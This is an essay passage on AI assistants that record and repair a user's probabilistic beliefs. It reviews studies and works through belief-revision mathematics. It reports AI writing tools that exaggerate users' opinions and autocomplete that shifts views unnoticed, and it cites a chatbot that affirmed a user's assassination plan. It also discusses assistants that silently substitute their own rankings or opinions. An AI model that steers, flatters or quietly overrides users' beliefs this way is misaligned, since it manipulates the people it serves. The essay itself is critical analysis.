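The closest test with AI is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with each of three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. An AI model then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

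People edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On 100-point scales, they judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions, and the writers to be 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. The AI distorted readers' impressions most when it had only the rating to work from, but it also distorted them when it rewrote the person's own paragraph.

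The study measured how writers came across to readers, which may differ from what they think. Someone with a firm opinion may write a weak paragraph, and the AI's stronger version could then be closer to her view. Comparing readers' impressions with the writer's own rating would be a more direct test. Still, a map needs to show how sure someone is, and an assistant that makes people sound surer than they do in their own words is a poor source of that information.

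Röttger and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, some of whom had to click through a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those who saw a warning edited the AI's text no more than the others and liked it about as much. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Generating several drafts and picking the one whose position seemed closest to the writer's cut the exaggeration by 55 per cent, but people then preferred the AI's version in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59. A company that chose its summaries by how often users approve them could therefore end up with the less faithful ones.

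### Freedom to edit

The third premise is that the user could have changed anything she disliked. This is true of most writing assistants and may be partly why people don't worry about them. The first widely reported evidence that such assistants can still change users' views came from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

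The model behind that assistant is now very old, but a follow-up helps explain how the influence works. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a similar assistant, then asked them what they had been thinking as they watched a replay. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had worked out what to say next, so people considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of looking for their own ideas. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another noticed having drifted from a neutral position but didn't mind, explaining, "I can always change it."

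Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to cover it, even after the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written. But the interviews point to a weakness in approval. "Do I agree with this?" is an easier question than "What do I think?", and many more statements will pass it. A user could honestly agree with every line of a map that leaves out what she would have said herself.

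A larger study from 2026, by Mor Naaman's team at Cornell University, included two experiments with over 2,500 people in total and covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that people who saw slanted autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who hadn't accepted any of the suggested text. About three quarters of those who saw suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

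Warnings failed here too. Naaman told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that the team warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

Some of the shift may have been ordinary persuasion. In one suggestion, the assistant wrote that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and anyone convinced by this argument had a reason to change her mind. But the assistant gave arguments for only one side, and most participants didn't notice, so they couldn't allow for it as they might have with a chatbot that openly argued a case.

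### When the user comes to agree with the map

Even a user who reads carefully, notices mistakes and edits freely may agree with her map partly because of the tool. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) discusses how people and chatbots can build false beliefs together. It starts from a thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address there. Some philosophers count the notebook as part of his memory. On this view, a false entry both misinforms him and becomes part of how he remembers.

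Osler argues that people can use chatbots in this way too, but that a chatbot also replies. It can agree with a belief, add detail and make the belief feel as if two parties have established it. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who spent weeks in 2021 telling an AI companion about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He said he was a trained assassin, and the chatbot told him that he was well trained and that the plan could work. He then went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

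Chail had a clinical diagnosis of delusions, and Osler makes a philosophical argument and does not estimate how often milder cases occur. But agreeable chatbots may be hard to get rid of. Osler told Live Science, in *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, that users objected when OpenAI released a less flattering model in 2025.

A belief map could easily come to work like Otto's notebook. Chail brought his false belief to the chatbot, whereas the woman's 0.7 would have started as the assistant's error. If she came to believe it, asking her to approve the map again a year later would not reveal the mistake, because the number would match her opinion.

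## Repairing contradictions: which belief gives way

She may not notice a mistake when she approves the map a second time, but checking the arithmetic sometimes reveals one. A program can find a contradiction between credences without any information about unemployment. Removing the contradiction is harder because there are several possible repairs, and they can lead her to opposite conclusions.

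The woman with the unemployment forecast gave 0.9 to AI doing most office work (A), 0.8 to unemployment above 15 per cent if that happens (B given A), and 0.3 to B by itself, which is too low because her first two numbers already put A and B together at 0.72. B can also come true without A, so

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The probability that B is true and A is false can't exceed 0.1, because she gives "not A" only 0.1. So if she keeps her other two numbers, her credence in B must lie between 0.72 and 0.82.

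She could also keep 0.3 and lower either the probability of B given A to 0.3 / 0.9 (about 0.33) or the probability of A to 0.3 / 0.8 (0.375).

| Repair | A | B given A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Lower B given A | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Lower A | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Raising B reverses her forecast, while lowering either A or B given A preserves it. But those last two repairs would give her different reasons to feel safe. If she works in an office, lowering A means she will probably keep her job. Lowering B given A means AI will probably do most of the work in offices like hers, but most people will still have jobs somewhere.

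Raising B by 0.42 is also the smallest change to a single number. The alternatives are a change of 0.47 to B given A or 0.525 to A. So an assistant that followed the harmless-sounding rule "change one number as little as possible" would tell a woman who doubts that unemployment will soar to expect that it will.

### Changing every number a little

An assistant could instead spread the change over all three numbers. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, describe a forecaster with nearly the same problem, who gives 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both. The first two numbers imply 0.32 for rain on both days. They compare reconciling such numbers to surveying, where measured angles and distances never quite fit the laws of geometry and the surveyor adjusts them all slightly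 until they do. Asking a person again is less informative than repeating a survey measurement, because she remembers her earlier answer.

The usual method is to find the coherent numbers that differ least from the ones the person gave. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, calls this "minimal mutilation". Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, tried it on students' estimates about the weather. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but a program found coherent numbers that were close to theirs and more accurate.

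"Nearest" needs a measure of distance, and a common choice is the sum of the squared changes. If a, c and b are the repaired values of A, B given A, and B, the program has to make

(a − 0.9)² + (c − 0.8)² + (b − 0.3)²

as small as possible while keeping b at least as large as a × c. Since her 0.3 is too low, the program raises b only as far as it must, to exactly a × c. Putting a × c in place of b and setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

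a = 0.9 − c × (ac − 0.3)

c = 0.8 − a × (ac − 0.3)

The solution is a = 0.771, b = 0.499 and c = 0.647. (As a check, ac − 0.3 is 0.199, 0.9 − 0.647 × 0.199 is 0.771, and 0.8 − 0.771 × 0.199 is 0.647.) The squared changes add up to 0.08, compared with 0.18 for raising B alone. This is the smallest repair by that measure, but it changes all three of her opinions and moves a forecast of "probably not" to about even odds.

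The same method gives a different answer if the map records the chance of A and B together instead of the chance of B given A. Her numbers imply that this chance is 0.72, which breaks only the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than B. That rule doesn't involve the probability of A, so it stays at 0.9, and the method moves the other two numbers to their average, (0.72 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.51. The chance of B given A therefore drops to 0.51 / 0.9, or about 0.57.

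Suppose, finally, that the program treats her answer about B as more reliable and gives it four times the weight. It then looks for the number x that minimizes

(x − 0.72)² + 4 × (x − 0.3)²

which is (0.72 + 4 × 0.3) / 5, or 0.384. The table also includes a version that measures distance in log-odds, a scale that stretches the differences near 0 and 1.

| What the program minimizes | A | B given A | B |
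|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes to her three numbers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The same, measured in log-odds | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Squared changes, with "A and B" in place of "B given A" | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| The same, with four times the weight on B | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Each row shows the smallest possible repair by its own standard, but high unemployment is a toss-up in the first row, slightly more likely than not in two others, and clearly less likely than not in another.

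### Why the distance, the variables and the weights are choices

A simple example from Pettigrew shows how the choice of distance measure changes the repair. Amira, an expert on influenza, assigns 0.5 to the next pandemic coming in 2019 and 0.1 to its not coming then, so her credences add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Minimizing squared distance adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, multiplies each by the same factor, giving 0.83 and 0.17. Both measures have serious defenders. Pettigrew proves that each goes naturally with a particular way of averaging several experts' opinions, so a view about averaging gives someone a reason to prefer one of the distances, though this doesn't help much when the map contains only one person's beliefs.

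A practical reason for using log-odds, according to Lindley and colleagues, is that people tend to be more precise, in absolute terms, about probabilities near 0 or 1 than about those near a half. Using log-odds changes the woman's 0.9 less and her other two numbers more. Whether that is appropriate depends on how much thought she gave to the 0.9.

Recording "A and B" instead of "B given A" can change the repair, even though with A at 0.9 either one determines the other. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, point out a similar problem in merging forecasts from several experts. A meteorologist who gives a 70 per cent chance of clouds adds no information by also giving a 30 per cent chance of sun, but the extra statement can change the merged forecast. They propose methods that avoid this, but only for experts who are each already coherent. On a belief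 map, repeating a belief has the same effect as giving it extra weight. If the assistant had entered her forecast about B twice in slightly different words, the third row of the table would give 0.44 instead of 0.51.

An assistant can get the weights, at least, by asking the user. Lindley and colleagues asked a subject for a range around each probability, then gave more weight to the probabilities with narrower ranges. In their method, halving a range's width quadruples the weight. The last row of the table therefore shows the woman's result if she put the probability of B between 0.2 and 0.4, and the probability of A and B together between 0.52 and 0.92.

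An assistant can't work out these weights from the credences alone. As Lindley and colleagues note, most people are very sure that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and much less sure of any figure for a thumbtack landing on its head. The woman's 0.9 is her most extreme number, but it could be the one she would drop most readily after reading a good article.

### A belief she never stated

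All of these repairs, including the three that change a single number, have something odd in common. Each stops as soon as the contradiction disappears, which is when P(B) equals P(A) × P(B | A). In the formula for P(B), this leaves nothing for the part without A:

P(not A) × P(B | not A) = 0

Since every repair leaves some chance that A is false, P(B | not A) has to be 0. The repaired map therefore implies that if AI doesn't do most office work, unemployment cannot exceed 15 per cent for any reason, including war or a banking crisis. The woman never said this and would probably think it absurd. In the first row of the table of nearest repairs, the probability that AI doesn't do most office work is 0.23.

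An assistant can avoid this by also asking how likely such high unemployment is without office automation. Suppose she says 0.1. If she then repairs the map by raising B, the new value is 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, close to the earlier 0.72. If she lowers A instead, it has to fall to 0.29 rather than 0.375. Minimizing the squared distance across all four numbers gives 0.78 for A, 0.64 for B given A, 0.05 for B given not A, and 0.51 for B. The extra question makes little difference to her forecast, but it removes the program's assumption, which she never stated, that such high unemployment is impossible without office automation.

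### What the arguments for coherence prove

The case for repairing contradictions rests mainly on two arguments. One, the Dutch book argument, is about bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, which left philosophers to dispute what it was supposed to show.

A bookmaker could exploit the woman through trades at prices she considers fair. She pays 72 cents for a ticket worth 80 cents if A happens, because 0.9 × 80 is 72. If A happens, she spends the 80 cents on a ticket worth a dollar if B happens, so she has in effect paid 72 cents for a dollar if both happen. Meanwhile, she takes 30 cents from the bookmaker for a ticket worth a dollar if B happens. If both happen, the dollar she wins goes back to the bookmaker, and if B doesn't happen, neither side pays a dollar, so in both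 cases she loses 42 cents. If B happens without A, she owes a dollar and wins nothing, so she loses $1.42.

Few users will meet such a bookmaker, and a person can refuse to bet. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen asks whether the lost money is a symptom of a fault in logic. It is irrational to believe a statement while rejecting something it entails, and having more confidence in the statement than in what it entails seems to be the same kind of mistake. "A and B" entails B, but by the woman's numbers "A and B" has a probability of 0.72 and B only 0.3.

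The other argument is about accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces it to a theorem Joyce published in 1998, which shows that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out. Hess and Levine describe a later version, by Predd and colleagues, that identifies such a set. It applies to every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really think. Each of these rules has a matching measure of distance, and the coherent set nearest to the incoherent one by that measure always scores better than it.

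Squared distance matches a penalty that adds up the squared errors, where each error is the gap between the probability she gave a statement and 1 if it turns out true or 0 if it turns out false. The theorem is about statements rather than conditional probabilities, so the comparison has to use the version of her map with "A and B". That version assigns 0.9 to A, 0.72 to "A and B" and 0.3 to B. The nearest coherent numbers are 0.9, 0.51 and 0.51, in the same order.

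| What happens | Penalty for her numbers | Penalty after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| A without B | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| B without A | 1.82 | 1.31 |
| Neither | 1.42 | 1.33 |

The repaired numbers score better in every row. This result is stronger than the Dutch book because it doesn't depend on a bookmaker and it gives a specific replacement. But the replacement isn't unique. If A stays at 0.9 and the other two numbers are equal, anything from 0.47 to 0.55 also beats her original numbers whatever happens. So even with the scoring rule settled, the argument doesn't determine whether she should think high unemployment is more likely than not. If mistakes about B count four times as much, 0.38 is also guaranteed to beat her original numbers.

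Under the equal-weight rule, none of the three repairs that change a single number guarantees her a smaller penalty. If she raises B to 0.72 and unemployment stays low, her penalty will be larger than if she had done nothing. Raising B could still be right. She may have given 0.3 without thinking about AI at all, in which case 0.72 could be much closer to what her evidence supports. The theorem shows that she has a better option than her current numbers, but it doesn't account for her reasons for any of them.

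The Dutch book argument doesn't favor one repair either, because any of them would protect her. If she raises B, she will no longer sell the 30-cent ticket. If she lowers A or B given A, she will no longer pay 72 cents for the pair of bets. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, wrote in 1954 that an inconsistency can usually be removed in many ways, "among which the theory gives no guidance for choosing" (quoted by Lindley and colleagues).

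### Ranking beliefs

Philosophers of science had found the same problem in failed experiments. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself, because its predictions also depend on assumptions about the instruments and other parts of physics. If a prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to beliefs in general, arguing that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

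In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) describes a database containing the statements that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. One of the four statements has to be given up, and logic doesn't determine which. Someone who gives up the claim about European swans still has to decide whether to believe that all other European swans are white, or only those outside Sweden.

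Gärdenfors helped to create the standard theory of such changes, which Carlos Alchourrón, David Makinson and he published in 1985. It is known as AGM after their initials. It deals with plain beliefs rather than credences, so the woman's map would contain roughly these three:

- AI will do most office work.
- If it does, unemployment will exceed 15 per cent.
- Unemployment will not exceed 15 per cent.

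Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. AGM begins by finding the largest consistent sets, which here are the three possible pairs. A selection function then picks the best pair. If several tie for best, the woman keeps only the beliefs they share. In a three-way tie, she would lose all three beliefs, which is cautious but leaves her with no view on the future of work.

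The theory's rules limit the selection by requiring, for example, that the result be consistent and that two statements with the same meaning be treated the same way. But many selection functions satisfy these rules and still drop different beliefs. To choose between them, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), one belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and the least entrenched beliefs are given up first. A law of nature usually ranks above a report of a single fact because it explains more. Savage similarly wrote that people give up opinions they are unsure of to keep those they are sure of, though he complained that he couldn't make "sure" precise.

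Under AGM, a new statement that conflicts with old beliefs always stays, which could also cause trouble in an interview. This rule makes sense if the new statement reports an observation, such as seeing a black swan, although the encyclopedia describes it as the most disputed of the basic rules for revision. But the woman's statements are all her own opinions, and the "new" one is just the one the assistant asked about last. If the assistant treated her latest answer as the new information, the order of its questions would determine which belief she kept.

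### Who supplies the ranking

When an assistant proposes a repair, it is using some ranking, even if nobody wrote one down. "Keep the latest answer" and "change the number that has to move least" are both rankings. Another paper called *Belief Revision*, on the philosopher John Pollock's website, notes that such rankings could be taken to reflect personal preferences. That is fine if the preferences are the user's, but if they come from a designer's default or a model's tendencies and she goes along with them, the assistant has steered her.

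The model may also rank her beliefs by how plausible it finds them. Lindley and colleagues distinguish an "internal" approach, which estimates what the person really thinks, from an "external" approach, in which an investigator uses her statements as evidence in forming their own view of the world. In one of their examples, a person gives a probability of 0.6 to a statement and 0.3 to its opposite. The internal approach gives the statement 0.65. An investigator who started at even odds and considers the person a fairly good forecaster ends up at 0.77, because a good forecaster would be more likely to give those numbers if the statement were true.

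Either number may be useful, but only 0.65 is an estimate of her opinion. An assistant that wrote 0.77 on the map would be recording its own opinion. It would also be doing so if it lowered her 0.8 because it had read that automation rarely causes mass unemployment, instead of telling her what it had read.

Even the internal approach assumes, perhaps wrongly, that she has coherent credences and that the interview distorted them. Pettigrew sets aside errors of measurement and assumes that people's actual credences conflict. If the woman said 0.8 only because the assistant had just asked a string of questions about lost jobs, the assistant should ask again in a different way, and the contradiction may disappear. If she really holds all three opinions, she has to change at least one of them.

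The simplest way to find out is to ask what each number is based on. Gärdenfors describes the foundations theory, a rival to AGM in which people keep track of their reasons and give up beliefs that no longer have any. A belief map suits this approach because it already links statements to the reasons for them. The woman may say that her 0.3 came from an official forecast that ignored AI, which would favour raising B, or that her 0.8 was a guess, which would favour lowering the 0.8. But the map contains only the reasons that came up in the interview, so a belief may look unsupported just because the assistant never asked about it.

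Lindley and colleagues accept that people could often resolve their own inconsistencies as they see fit, but prefer a formal model because it shows what information the choice depends on. When three numbers conflict, an assistant can show the woman all the repairs and what each implies, then let her choose. That would be tiring on a map with two hundred statements and dozens of conflicts. A program that adjusts everything at once is much more tempting there, but its effects are also much harder to follow.

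### Leaving the contradiction in place

She could also leave the map unrepaired for now. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) observes that coherence may require a change without specifying how to make it. Someone who knows that her beliefs conflict but can't yet tell which is wrong might do better to mark the conflict and keep thinking than to pick a repair at random. Once she accepts a repair, the numbers are consistent and nothing on the map shows that she ever had doubts. Philosophers who recommend reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting beliefs to one another until they fit, usually expect it to take a while.

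The harm from waiting depends on what uses the map. A program that reasons by classical logic can derive any statement from a contradiction, so from a black bird and the four statements about swans it could conclude that Sweden is in Asia. Conflicting credences don't make every statement derivable, but they do give two answers to the same question, 0.3 if the program looks up B directly and at least 0.72 if it calculates B from the other numbers. The woman might turn down insurance against losing her job because of one answer, and sell her shares the same week because of the other.

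Another option is to replace single credences with ranges. Suppose she gives 0.7 to 0.95 for A, 0.4 to 0.9 for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.4 for B. These ranges contain coherent combinations, so she no longer contradicts herself. The program can still use arithmetic to narrow the ranges, without choosing which belief she should give up. Since A is at least 0.7 and B given A is at least 0.4, B must be at least 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Since B is at most 0.4, B given A can't exceed 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57.

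Instead, the widths of her ranges determined which belief gave way. If she had been surer about AI and less sure about unemployment, giving 0.85 to 0.95 for A, 0.7 to 0.9 for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.7 for B, the same arithmetic would have put B between 0.6 and 0.7. This is better than a hidden weight because she sets the widths and can see them. But an assistant that suggests a range can still influence the result, and people can avoid any contradiction by making their ranges so wide that they learn very little from the map. Ranges can also leave a practical question open. For example, her range of 0.28 to 0.4 doesn't settle whether to buy insurance that costs 35 cents for each dollar it pays out if unemployment passes 15 per cent, since that is a good buy at 0.4 but a bad one at 0.28.

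## Whether a more coherent set of beliefs is a better one

Making beliefs coherent takes effort and may lead the user to give up one that was right, so she needs some reason to think it will leave her better off. The most direct reason is accuracy. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones is guaranteed to reduce their total squared error by at least the squared distance between the two sets.

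The woman with the unemployment forecast is guaranteed a reduction of only about 0.09 in a penalty of at least 0.58. For someone whose beliefs are already nearly coherent, the guaranteed reduction is close to zero.

### How much one person gains

People whose beliefs are badly incoherent can gain more, as an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts shows. The analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the detainee had.

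The four probabilities should have added up to 1. The average total was 1.54 among analysts who worked as they liked, and 1.77 among those who used a structured method their employer taught for comparing hypotheses. But when the same analysts gave probabilities for just two groups, friendly and hostile tribes, the totals were close to 1.

The researchers then replaced each analyst's numbers with the nearest coherent ones. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so each drops by 0.05. The table shows the average distance from the correct probabilities, which the researchers calculated by assuming that the traits were independent within each tribe. The last two rows follow from the same correct probabilities and show what someone could have scored without using the traits.

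| Probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' own numbers | 0.23 |
| Analysts' numbers, made coherent | 0.15 |
| Average of all 50 analysts, made coherent | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, made coherent | 0.21 |
| A quarter for every tribe | 0.14 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |

Making the estimates coherent cut the typical analyst's error by 35 per cent. But it cut the error of random numbers by about as much, so the gain doesn't show that the adjustment brought out anything the analysts knew. The adjustment takes the same amount off every number, so an analyst who thought the wrong tribe was the most likely would still think so afterwards. Someone who ignored the traits and copied the population shares would have been more accurate than the average analyst, even after the adjustment.

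*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) supports the basic finding. In its experiment, people gave some probabilities directly, and others were derived from their judgments of how likely one thing was relative to another. Making the probabilities coherent always improved accuracy. However, people were about equally overconfident with both methods, and someone can follow the rules of probability and still be overconfident.

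### What a group gains from its coherent members

Other studies use coherence to decide whose opinion should count for more. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) makes each person's numbers coherent, then gives more weight to people whose numbers needed less adjustment. The combined forecast was up to 30 per cent better than a simple average. Both are group forecasts, so the figure doesn't measure how much any one person's forecasts improved.

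The data came from 58 students who gave the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, one set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. One group saw the four statements on a topic together. The other group went through all the other topics before seeing the next statement on the same topic.

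Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, analysed these answers again, along with those of 2,858 people who had worked on probability puzzles about turtles. One of the weighting formulas they compared was

weight = e^(−β × d)

where d is the distance from a person's numbers to the nearest coherent ones, and β sets how harshly the formula treats incoherence. An intelligence analyst who gave 0.5 to each of the four tribes would have a d of 0.5. With β at 5, that analyst would get 8 per cent of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

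Coherence weighting reduced the group's error by up to 21.4 per cent on the general knowledge questions and up to 38 per cent on the turtle puzzles, compared with equal weights. Collins and colleagues had already made everyone's numbers coherent, so these gains came from the weighting alone. They are the best results among many combinations of formula, harshness and group size. With the intelligence analysts, coherence weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

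Coherence helps directly on the turtle puzzles, because the correct answers follow from the rules of probability. Its link to accuracy is less obvious for factual questions, such as who first walked on the moon. Collins and colleagues point out that someone who knows it was Armstrong will assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one or the other", and will be coherent without trying. Someone who is guessing has to remember her earlier guesses and make the new ones fit. That is hard with dozens of questions in between, and the weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. When the statements are side by side, a guesser can make her answers coherent by adding up the numbers, so she can look like an expert.

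A belief map puts related statements side by side and flags any that conflict. This makes coherence easy, so a coherent map is poor evidence that its owner knows the subject. Coherence on one topic also reveals little about another. When the related statements appeared together, weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics made almost no difference. People can also be coherent by accident, as when four participants in the turtle studies answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but off by about 0.25 on average.

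Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, offer a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. It may help an organisation choose forecasters. But comparing people can't show what happens when a program makes someone's beliefs coherent, because the program gives that person consistent numbers without the knowledge that usually goes with them.

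### Reasons that move to fit the verdict

People also make their beliefs fit together without a program, and the results are less reassuring. As someone approaches a decision, her opinions of the separate arguments move until most of them favour the same side. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. "Coherence" has a looser meaning here than in the rules of probability. A person can think there are good arguments on both sides of a question without contradicting herself, so the shift doesn't fix an inconsistency.

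In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), students acted as judges in an invented libel case. Smith, a shareholder in a software company called Quest, posted a gloomy message about it on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

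Before they heard of the case, students had rated similar claims in short, separate scenarios. Holyoak and Simon turned the ratings into a score from −5 (for Smith) to 5 (for Quest). Students who later found for Quest started at 0.4 on average, and those who found for Smith at −0.2. After the verdict, the averages were 1.4 and −1.6. Hardly any of the six points correlated with each other or with the eventual verdict at first, but nearly all of them did afterwards.

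The 48 students in the main analysis split almost evenly, with 26 finding for Quest and 22 for Smith, but three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The shift mostly did not come from students defending a verdict they had already given. Some students had to wait for another judge's ruling before they decided, and their ratings had already shifted about as much by then. Stating a preliminary leaning might have committed them to it, but Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, found shifts even in students who were only asked to memorise or understand the case.

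Another of the 1999 experiments suggests that people may not realise they have changed their minds. A week after the verdict, 18 students tried to recall their original ratings. Among those who had found for Smith, the recalled ratings averaged −1.3, while the original ratings had averaged −0.3. Those who had found for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With so few students, the difference could be chance.

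Holyoak and Simon gave 64 more students the same case but varied Smith's past, to see how far a single change would spread. In one version he had a record of honest criticism, and in the other he had a record of harming and libelling companies. Of the students who read the first version, 28 per cent decided for Quest, compared with 78 per cent of those who read the second. Opinions on the other points, including whether the message had caused the collapse, shifted in the same direction.

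Some of that movement is reasonable, because a man with a history of libel is more likely to have posted something false. But his past is not evidence about whether the internet resembles a newspaper or whether the law should regulate online speech. Ratings of those two points moved in the same direction as the rest, though not by enough to rule out chance.

### One good location

A later experiment shows this more clearly, because the decisive fact gave no reason to change the other ratings. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to choose between two jobs. One had a short commute and a private office. The other had a slightly higher salary and more holiday, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. The researchers then placed one job, chosen at random, in a lively part of town with good shops and restaurants, and the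 other in a dull industrial area.

Most students chose by location. When the job with the private office was in the lively area, 92 per cent took it. When it was in the industrial area, 72 per cent took the other job. That was reasonable, but the students also came to like the other features of the job they had chosen more, and those of the rejected job less, than they had before seeing the offers. They gave more importance to the commute, the office or the holidays if the job they had chosen was better on that point. Salary was the only feature whose importance didn't clearly shift to favour the chosen job.

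Good restaurants nearby don't make a cubicle more pleasant to work in. But the ratings changed only in degree, and no one began to prefer a lower salary or a longer commute. In a second experiment, without the difference in location, the students had to postpone their choice because one of the companies might be sold. By then, ratings had already shifted among those leaning towards the better-paid job, but not clearly among the others.

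The shifts often fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job experiment with 28 students, and a week later the students' ratings had returned to about where they started. In another experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shifts disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that chose the better-paid job in the first pair.

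It helps that the shift fades when people choose a job and move on. These students had also learned that the offers were no longer available, so they had no reason to think about them again. A belief map, however, keeps the ratings its owner gave when the shift was strongest and shows them to her whenever she comes back. The experiments on false survey answers suggest that people put considerable trust in a record of their own opinions, so a change that would have faded by the evening could last for years.

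### When the conclusion comes first

Participants' own leanings were enough to move their ratings in these experiments, and a conclusion displayed on a screen may well do the same, though no participant saw one. Suppose that ten minutes into the interview the assistant shows the woman a provisional figure of 0.7 for high unemployment, then asks her to rate the strength of six arguments. She may rate the arguments for high unemployment a little higher than she otherwise would, and those against it a little lower. The program recalculates and gets 0.8. The map now looks well supported because nearly everything on it points to the same conclusion.

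If she had judged each argument separately, their agreement would be good evidence for the conclusion. Here the conclusion influenced her ratings, so they can't support it. If she changed them only because of the figure on the screen, the assistant has steered her, even though she entered every rating herself.

Reasoning back from a conclusion to its premises can be sound. If the woman learned that unemployment had passed 15 per cent, she would have some reason to think AI had taken over office work, because she would have new information about the world. But if she believes in high unemployment only because she expects AI to do office work, her belief about unemployment can't make her any surer about AI, because she would be counting the same reason twice.

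An assistant could avoid part of the problem by withholding its calculation until the user has rated everything, but not all of it, since the students who only memorised the case shifted too. It would also do harm if it treated mixed arguments as a fault, because a user who finds three good arguments on each side may have understood the subject well.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers nevertheless think that adjusting beliefs to one another is the right way to reason, at least if people do it deliberately. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s while asking what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that people test rules and particular inferences against each other, dropping a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept and dropping an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. Goodman saw that this was circular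 but thought the circle was virtuous.

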